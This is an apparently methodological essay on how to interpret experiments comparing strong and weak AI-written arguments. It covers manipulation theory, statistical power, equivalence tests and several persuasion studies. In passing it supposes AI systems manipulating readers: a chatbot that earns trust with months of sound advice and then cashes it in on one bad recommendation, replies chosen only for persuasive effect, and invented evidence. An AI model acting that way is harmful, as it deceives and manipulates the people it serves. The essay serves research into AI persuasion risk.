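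If weak arguments put readers off, tone and assertion account for 5 of the strong version's 6 points, and the strong arguments add only 1. Most of the difference between the strong and weak versions then comes from readers reacting against the weak arguments. That reaction is itself a response to reasons, but it would be wrong to say that good reasons produced half of the persuasion.

A fourth group that reads only an assertion that the charge is a good idea could separate the explanations, because the persuasive effect would be 3, 0 or 5 points depending on which explanation is right. The assertion should match the other messages in length and tone, which is hard to do without giving reasons. A model told to fill 300 words this way will probably tell stories or appeal to feelings, as GPT-4 did in the conspiracy conversations without facts, and these can persuade people too. The table also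 assumes that the effects add up, but tone may matter less in a version that makes readers think harder.

Even a bare assertion can persuade people partly for good reasons. If a chatbot has usually been right about local transport, its opinion is some evidence. The message may also remind people of reasons they already had, such as yesterday's traffic jam.

Whatever the reason, a persuader with only weak arguments still gets half the effect of one with strong arguments, which may be enough for someone who can send millions of messages cheaply.

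### Manipulators who give good reasons

People can respond to reasons while someone manipulates them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against the common view that manipulators must bypass or subvert a person's reasoning. In one of his cases, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims you can easily check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you for those two months, although he engaged your reason throughout and you had good reason to trust him.

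In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she campaigned on it. She adopts the most popular policies on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins, then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us assume that the popular policies were also the right ones, so that people who voted for her platform did so for good reasons. He still thinks she acted manipulatively, because she chose her arguments only for their effect.

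If a researcher had tested strong and weak versions of the candidate's speeches, the strong ones would presumably have won more support. But the experiment would have missed the problem, because her real priorities would not have appeared in any of the speeches. Gorin's verdicts rely on our intuitions about his cases, and one could object that she did nothing wrong by giving good arguments and that the real problem was hiding her priorities. The experiment would miss the problem on that view too. Similarly, a chatbot could give sound advice for months and then use the trust it had earned for one bad recommendation, and tests of its earlier messages would look reassuring.

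In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. Both parts of this definition describe the influencer, and Klenk explicitly rejects definitions on which an act stops being manipulative when the target sees through it. A quality effect measures how readers react, so it can't show whether an AI's influence was manipulative in this sense. Klenk doesn't say what it is to be manipulated, and he thinks manipulative action is often permissible, for instance when parents influence young children.

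In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he calls this disregard "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators were lazy. He also applies the idea to AI. On this view, a video recommender that chooses whatever keeps people watching is manipulative, even if nobody intended that. The same would apply to the version of GPT-4o that wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect on opinion. If its readers respond to reasons, its replies will tend to contain good reasons, but only because good reasons persuade those readers.

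An experimenter could test for indifference by changing the audience instead of the argument. The system would choose replies for two groups of simulated readers, one that responds only to good arguments and one that responds equally to poor ones. If it stops giving good reasons to the second group, it was using those reasons only as a means of persuasion. Klenk suggests a similar comparison between the method an influencer chose and the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. He concedes that researchers still have to work out how to apply his view in practice, and that it could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the main attempts to define manipulation and suggests that it may not have a definition.

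A reader's good reasoning can help a deceiver. Suppose a chatbot invents bus times for thirty cities. A careless reader skips the figures and moves 3 points because of the message's tone, while a careful reader checks that the cities resemble her own and that there are enough of them, and moves 6. She moves the extra 3 points because she responds to reasons, and the chatbot gained them by lying. Invented facts seem to have persuaded people well in the conspiracy experiments, so a large quality effect may partly measure how much a persuader could gain by making up evidence.

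### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Philosophers who study moral responsibility have a more detailed account of what it takes to respond to reasons. According to Fischer and Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998), a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, people have the control relevant to moral responsibility when their actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They distinguish *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the ability to act on them.

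Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the distinction with a concert ticket. Someone who buys a ticket for $50 is receptive to some extent if she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would not have recognised $6 million as a sufficient reason too, the way she recognises reasons would be odd. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the cases in which someone recognises reasons to form an understandable pattern. For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

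A quality effect is evidence that some readers recognised a difference in reasons and let it affect their opinion. An experiment with only two messages can't show whether support keeps rising as the evidence gets stronger. The experimenter could add a third, so that the messages cite evidence from two, ten and thirty cities. Average support of 53, 55 and 56 is what we would expect if readers were responding to the evidence. If it were 53, 51 and 56, ten cities would have persuaded readers less than two, and the experimenter should suspect that they were responding to something else, such as the wording.

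Someone can respond to reasons in an understandable pattern and still miss some of them. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility, yet they think he isn't responsible for slapping you, because he can't recognise your pain as a reason not to. Likewise, readers may care how many cities a chatbot cites but never ask whether it picked only the successful ones. An experiment that varies the number of cities would find a quality effect, but these readers would still have no defence against a chatbot that selects its examples.

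Responding to reasons is also not enough if the person's way of weighing them isn't their own. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) gives the example of *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which someone is secretly under mind control. Such a person might still respond to reasons. A milder case would be someone who has got all their news for a year from a chatbot that dismisses official statistics. They may weigh arguments consistently, but by standards they picked up from the chatbot, and a quality effect would not show where those standards came from.

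These comparisons have limits. Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about responsibility for actions, not changes of opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have explored how the total manipulation in debates about free will relates to ordinary manipulation.

### What a quality effect rules out

A quality effect is informative despite these objections. People may well agree with chatbots because the chatbots are fluent, patient and confident, and would agree just as much if the arguments were worse. If well-matched strong and weak versions of a message have different effects, this explanation is false for at least some readers, because the content affected them.

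When strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, manipulation is still possible, but persuaders who can offer only poor reasons gain less. In the invented experiment, they gain 3 points instead of a possible 6. The side of a debate with better evidence therefore has an advantage, and showing people why an argument is weak may reduce its effect. The advantage could disappear if a persuader invents evidence that readers can't distinguish from real evidence.

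## What follows when the difference is small or absent

Suppose the congestion-charge experiment instead gives an average of 50 in the control group and 56 among readers of both the strong and weak versions. The AI has persuaded people, but better arguments have not persuaded them any further, so the quality effect is zero. At least five explanations fit these averages, and more than one may be true, so the result alone doesn't show that readers ignored the reasons or that a chatbot with a bad case does as well as one with a good case.

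| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Readers ignore reasons, or treat good and bad ones alike | Trained judges confirm that the versions differ, many people take part, they have time to think and room to move, and opinions still don't differ |
| The weak version was not weak | Judges who don't know which version is which find the same faults in both |
| Readers did not think hard | A difference appears when readers have a stake in the issue or pause after each argument |
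| Opinions could not move further | Many readers were already near the end of the scale, and a difference appears among those who started further away |
| The study was too small | The confidence interval includes differences large enough to matter |

An experimenter can conclude that readers ignore reasons only after ruling out the other four explanations, because nobody can observe it directly. Even then, the conclusion could mean either that readers do not care whether a message gives reasons or that they want reasons but give bad ones as much credit as good ones.

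The evidence on AI persuasion fits the second possibility better, because the election chatbots persuaded less when they avoided facts, while the conspiracy chatbots persuaded well with invented ones. Vanguard's newspaper report *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, as saying that the results go against the view that people ignore facts that conflict with their political loyalties.

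### How many readers the experiment needs

The size of the study is the easiest explanation to check, since it requires only arithmetic. An experiment's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers per version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (quality effect)²

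where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. On a scale from 0 to 100, opinions on a political issue might have a standard deviation of 25 points. To detect a quality effect of 2 points, the experimenter needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 readers per version.

With 100 readers per version, the chance of detecting the same 2-point effect is only about 9%. A non-significant result would occur 95% of the time if argument quality had no effect and 91% of the time if the effect were 2 points, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two. The Nijmegen experiment that weakened only the likelihood of the benefits had 30 readers per version. Small studies also exaggerate the small effects they do detect. With 100 readers per version, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant, so a real 2-point effect, when detected, would look more than three times as large as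 it is.

Much of the 25-point spread arises because some people liked or disliked the charge before reading. The experimenter can remove most of it by asking for opinions beforehand and adjusting for them. If prior opinions correlate at 0.8 with later ones, they account for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance, which leaves 0.36. The experimenter then needs about 880 readers per version (2,450 × 0.36).

| Quality effect | Readers per version, opinion measured once | Readers per version, adjusting for prior opinion |
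|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 270 | 100 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 390 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many readers. It is even harder to find out whether the quality effect is 2 points larger for people with a stake in the issue than for people without one. That takes four groups of about 1,760 readers each, or roughly 7,000 in total, even after the adjustment.

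Adding more readers doesn't help if the experimenter has only one pair of messages. In the study of 24 models, the standard deviation between messages was 3.4 points, so two messages drawn at random could easily differ by 4 or 5 points for reasons unrelated to the experiment. An experimenter with one strong and one weak message might find no difference only because the weak one happened to be unusually persuasive. With fifty messages of each kind, the chance variation between the two averages falls to about 0.7 points.

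### Showing that a difference is negligible

An experiment can miss a small effect, so a non-significant result does not show that nothing happened, though people often read it that way. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 482 American adults made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made people more confident. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, and the article suggests that people may dismiss the challenge. That may be right, but if half of the participants met disagreement, the experiment would have missed a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation about two times in three.

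To support the claim that a difference is negligible, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*, which works as follows:

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest quality effect that would matter, and call it X.
2. Test whether the data rule out an advantage of X or more for the strong version.
3. Test whether they also rule out an advantage of X or more for the weak version.
4. If they rule out both, conclude that the difference is smaller than X.

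With the usual 5% level for each test, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −X and +X. Suppose X is 2 points and two experiments both find a quality effect of 0.3 points.

| Experiment | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readers per version, opinion measured once | −5.5 to 6.1 | Compatible with no effect and with a large one |
| 880 readers per version, adjusting for prior opinion | −0.9 to 1.5 | The quality effect is smaller than 2 points |

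Neither result is significant, but only the larger experiment supports a claim that argument quality made little difference. An experimenter who expects no difference needs slightly more people, about 960 per version, for an 80% chance of passing the test.

The choice of X should depend on how much the messages persuade. If they move opinion by 6 points, ruling out a quality effect of 2 points means that less than a third of the movement depended on having the better version. If they move opinion by 3 points, the same test leaves open that up to two-thirds of the movement did. Showing that readers are indifferent to quality therefore takes a very large sample when the messages have small effects. To show that less than a fifth of a 3-point effect depended on quality, X would have to be 0.6 points, which requires about 10,700 readers per version even after adjusting for prior opinion.

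A very large study can also find a quality effect that is statistically significant but negligible. If the confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points and X is 2, some readers responded to the better reasons, but the weak version did almost as well.

### Weak versions that are not weak

Even with enough readers, an experimenter can learn nothing if the weak version makes a decent case. This is a particular risk with language models, which write fluently even when told to argue badly and may word a poor reason for the congestion charge so sensibly that it becomes a fair one.

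People misjudge this too. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, ran four experiments on what happens when a message adds weak arguments to a strong one. Participants read short texts, written by people, in which a politician or a hospital spokesman argued for a proposal, and then rated the proposal from 1 to 5. The result described in a strong argument was clearly more desirable than those in the weak ones. For a railway line, the strong argument was that the journey would be thirty minutes shorter, and the weak ones were that the ride would be quieter, less curvy and less shaky.

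| Proposal | Weak arguments alone | Strong argument alone | Strong and weak together | Strong and moderate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.49 | 3.88 | 4.22 | |
| Extending a railway line | 2.70 | 3.75 | 3.47 | |
| Renovating a swimming pool | | 4.32 | 4.04 | |
| Annual health checks for young adults | | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

In three of the experiments, adding weak arguments made the strong one less persuasive. Obermaier and Koch suggest that people form an average impression of the arguments instead of adding them up. In the experiment about the cultural centre, however, the weak arguments helped. These were an extra window in the hall, softer lighting in the foyer and new tiles on the terrace. Participants rated their strength between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5, in the middle of the scale, and Obermaier and Koch concluded that the arguments had not been weak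 enough.

The quality effect shows the same problem. The strong argument alone beat the weak ones by 1.05 points for the railway but by only 0.39 for the cultural centre, where the arguments were closer in quality. If the cultural centre had been the only topic, a reader might have wrongly concluded that people care little about the quality of arguments.

The evidence that weak arguments do harm is only suggestive. Most groups had between 36 and 62 people, the researchers used one-tailed tests, and the weak arguments always came before the strong one. Most participants also had no firm opinion on the topics. Obermaier and Koch did not ask what people thought as they read, so averaging is only one possible explanation. Another is that people reasonably suspected that a politician who mentioned scratched tiles had run out of better reasons.

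Still, the results suggest a risk with messages written by AI. A model asked for four strong arguments for the congestion charge may find two good ones and add two weak ones. The weak ones would weaken the strong version as a whole, so the quality effect would shrink even if readers judged every argument sensibly. Judges should therefore assess each argument separately, as well as the whole message.

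The averaging pattern also seems to conflict with the finding that AI systems persuade better when they make more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of AI's advantage over expert debaters to the number of claims it makes. Both findings can be true if the chatbots' extra claims seemed at least moderately strong to readers, as the extra arguments about health checks did. If much of AI's persuasive effect comes from the number of claims, experimenters who give both versions the same number should also expect a smaller quality effect than they might have hoped.

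### Why rated strength is a poor manipulation check

After a null result, experimenters ask whether readers found the weak version weaker. Many include a manipulation check, in which readers rate how strong the arguments were. If the ratings don't differ, experimenters conclude that the versions were too similar and set the result aside.

Discarding experiments in which readers miss the flaw brings back the circularity that O'Keefe objected to. Suppose an experimenter runs ten experiments, in each of which the weak version has a real flaw that trained judges can identify. Readers notice the flaw in four experiments, where the quality effect is 4 points, and miss it in the other six, where the effect is zero. The average across all ten is 1.6 points. An experimenter who discards the six as failed manipulations reports an average of 4 and concludes that people respond well to the quality of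 arguments. But in those six experiments, an AI's weak argument would have persuaded readers as much as its strong one, because they didn't notice the flaw.

Obermaier and Koch came close to this problem when they used readers' ratings to explain the cultural centre. If any argument that helps is judged not to have been weak, no result could count against the claim that weak arguments do harm. But for the health checks, they made their predictions in advance. They had 55 students rate 21 arguments, then chose three with ratings below 2 out of 5 as weak and three with ratings between 3 and 3.5 as moderate. They predicted that the weak arguments would reduce persuasion and the moderate ones would increase it. Other people then read the messages, and both predictions were correct.

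This shows that the theory can fail, but it doesn't show that readers recognise poor support. The experiments support a claim about arguments that people find weak, and in these texts those were the ones that promised less attractive benefits.

Judges who apply fixed criteria can tell whether the experimenter changed the quality of the argument, while readers' ratings show only whether readers noticed. If judges and readers both find a difference, but readers think the same of the proposal whichever version they read, then they noticed the flaw and it didn't affect their opinion.

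Ratings of argument strength should come from a separate group. Readers who rate the arguments before giving their opinion may think about them more than they otherwise would, and those who rate them afterwards may call an argument strong because it has just convinced them.

### Engagement without extra persuasion

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a reader who thinks little will respond little to argument quality, so experimenters might try to rescue a null result by making people think harder. Argyle and colleagues tested whether an AI persuades more when it engages people more. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and with 1,819 about politics in school teaching, in each case against the participant's own view if they had one. The AI did this in one of four ways:

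- *Generic message.* GPT-4 wrote a single message without any information about the reader.
- *Tailored message.* It wrote a single message to suit the reader's background and politics.
- *Direct conversation.* It argued its case over six turns.
- *Motivational interview.* Over six turns, it asked questions that helped people find their own reasons to change their minds, without offering new arguments.

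A control group read about or discussed board games. Argyle and colleagues expected the generic message to persuade least and the motivational interview to persuade most. Instead, the messages and the direct conversation all moved opinion by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points more than the control. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive and had no significant effect on views about immigration.

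This null result is about engagement. Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue as persuasively as it could in every condition where it made arguments. They also had another model summarise the main argument in each text, and the summaries overlapped strongly across conditions. This design suited their purpose, since it kept the arguments similar while the format changed. But without a weak version of the arguments, the study can't be used to estimate the effect of argument quality.

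For the same reason, the result is only weak evidence against the elaboration likelihood model. The model predicts that more thought makes good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less persuasive. If readers found GPT-4's arguments middling, thinking harder about them might not have changed how persuasive they were. The questions people answered afterwards also didn't measure how much they had thought about the arguments, and someone can type six replies to a chatbot without thinking much.

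Argyle and colleagues write that their results mirror other work suggesting that the quality of a message's content matters more than engagement or tailoring. Their own experiments can't show that, because they kept the content much the same.

The null result is also less precise than it may seem. According to the paper, the design could detect differences as small as 2 points, or about 1.5 according to a later calculation. Since the messages moved opinion by only 2.5 to 4 points, an extra 1.5 would have been a gain of roughly 40 to 60%. In the Science study, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages, which on a 3-point effect would be an extra 1.2 to 1.6 points. The two studies may therefore agree, even though only one reported a benefit from conversation.

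### Arguing back less with an AI

People may also think differently when they know they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with a colleague, Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and tried to persuade them of the opposite view. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

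The researchers used what people wrote to measure how much they argued back. Those who believed their partner was an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine.

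Further experiments support this explanation. Tomaino reports that when researchers told participants the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued with the AI more and its advantage shrank. When participants got a message they couldn't answer, the AI had no advantage over a supposed human.

If people argue less with an AI than with a person, the quality effect could grow or shrink. It could shrink because people who argue back are likely to find the holes in a weak argument, so the weak version should lose less of its effect when it comes from an AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who think they are talking to a person move 6 points after the strong version and 2 after the weak one, while people who think they are talking to an AI move 8 and 7. The quality effect falls from 4 points to 1, although both groups read the same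 messages. An experimenter who studied only the AI could easily miss the 1-point effect and conclude that people don't respond to reasons.

But in Tomaino's account, much of the arguing was people finding more reasons for what they already believed. People who do that may resist good arguments as stubbornly as bad ones, and may weigh them more fairly when they listen instead. If so, the quality effect would be larger with an AI. Tomaino and Jung did not vary argument quality, so their experiments can't show which of these happens. A follow-up could combine their two labels with strong and weak versions of the same arguments. Telling people that the AI is open to persuasion might also be a more reliable way to make them scrutinise its arguments than just putting them in a conversation.

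Other evidence on whether the label matters is mixed. The magazine Reason reports that in a study of debates with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. Those people guessed who their opponent was, so it is unclear whether the belief led to the shift or the shift led to the belief. Tomaino and Jung, by contrast, controlled what people believed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations worked whether or not people recognised the AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI wrote in slightly simpler and less varied language, which would fit with less effort. The label may matter more for preferences, such as when to exercise, than for claims that a chatbot can rebut with facts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

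If people usually put little effort into judging what a chatbot tells them, a null result reflects ordinary use rather than a fault in the experiment. An experiment that gives readers a stake in the issue, or makes them pause after every argument, shows how well they can judge arguments when they try. Researchers need results from ordinary use to estimate how much harm an AI with bad arguments could do, and both kinds of result to learn whether encouraging people to think would protect them.

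### Opinions with no room to move

The difference between strong and weak arguments can also be small because ratings are already near the top of the scale. In Obermaier and Koch's swimming-pool experiment, the strong argument alone produced an average rating of 4.32 out of 5, so further arguments could have raised the average by at most 0.68.

The experimenter can check how many readers chose the top of the scale and calculate the effect of argument quality separately for readers who started below the middle. If the strong version does better only among them, the scale left too little room for the difference to show among the others. The experimenter should choose the cut-off in advance to avoid searching for any group that shows an effect.

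The format, rather than the scale, may also limit how far readers move, as may have happened when persuasion flattened with model size. A much stronger intervention, such as a long conversation with a well-informed person, would test this. If both versions moved readers by 6 points and the conversation moved similar readers by 12, the readers were still open to persuasion, and the two versions had the same effect for some other reason.

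If the strong and weak versions both leave opinion at 50, the control group's average, the quality effect is also zero, but there is no persuasion to explain. People may have already heard every argument on the topic.

### What to conclude from each result

In the table below, "equal" means that an equivalence test has ruled out a difference of X or more, and "judges" are trained people who don't know which version is meant to be weak. Unless a row says otherwise, both versions persuaded people, and readers' initial views left room for persuasion.

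| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The strong version persuades more, but by less than X | Some readers responded to the better reasons, and most of the effect did not depend on the difference between these two versions. |
| The difference is not significant and the interval includes X | No conclusion about readers. The experimenter needs more people or more messages. |
| The versions are equal, and judges find no difference in quality | The experiment didn't vary argument quality, so it can't show whether readers respond to it. |
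| The versions are equal, judges find a difference, and readers don't see it even when asked | Readers can't detect this flaw, and an AI could use it to persuade them. |
| The versions are equal, and readers see the difference when asked but respond to it only if they have a stake or pause to think | Readers can judge these reasons but don't do so in ordinary reading. |
| The versions are equal, and readers see the difference but don't respond to it even then | The quality of these reasons made little or no difference to what readers concluded. |
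| The versions are equal, and both persuade much more than a bare assertion | Readers respond to getting reasons, but not to how good these reasons are. |
| The versions are equal, and neither persuades more than a bare assertion | The arguments added little. The assertion, the tone or the source probably did the work. |
| Neither version moves opinion away from the control group's average | There is no persuasion to explain, so the result says little about how an AI persuades. |
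| Most readers end up near the top of the scale | The experimenter should repeat the test with people who disagree with the position. |
| The weak version persuades more | Readers may prefer the flawed argument, as when a chatbot invents better evidence than it could find, or the versions may differ in something else. |
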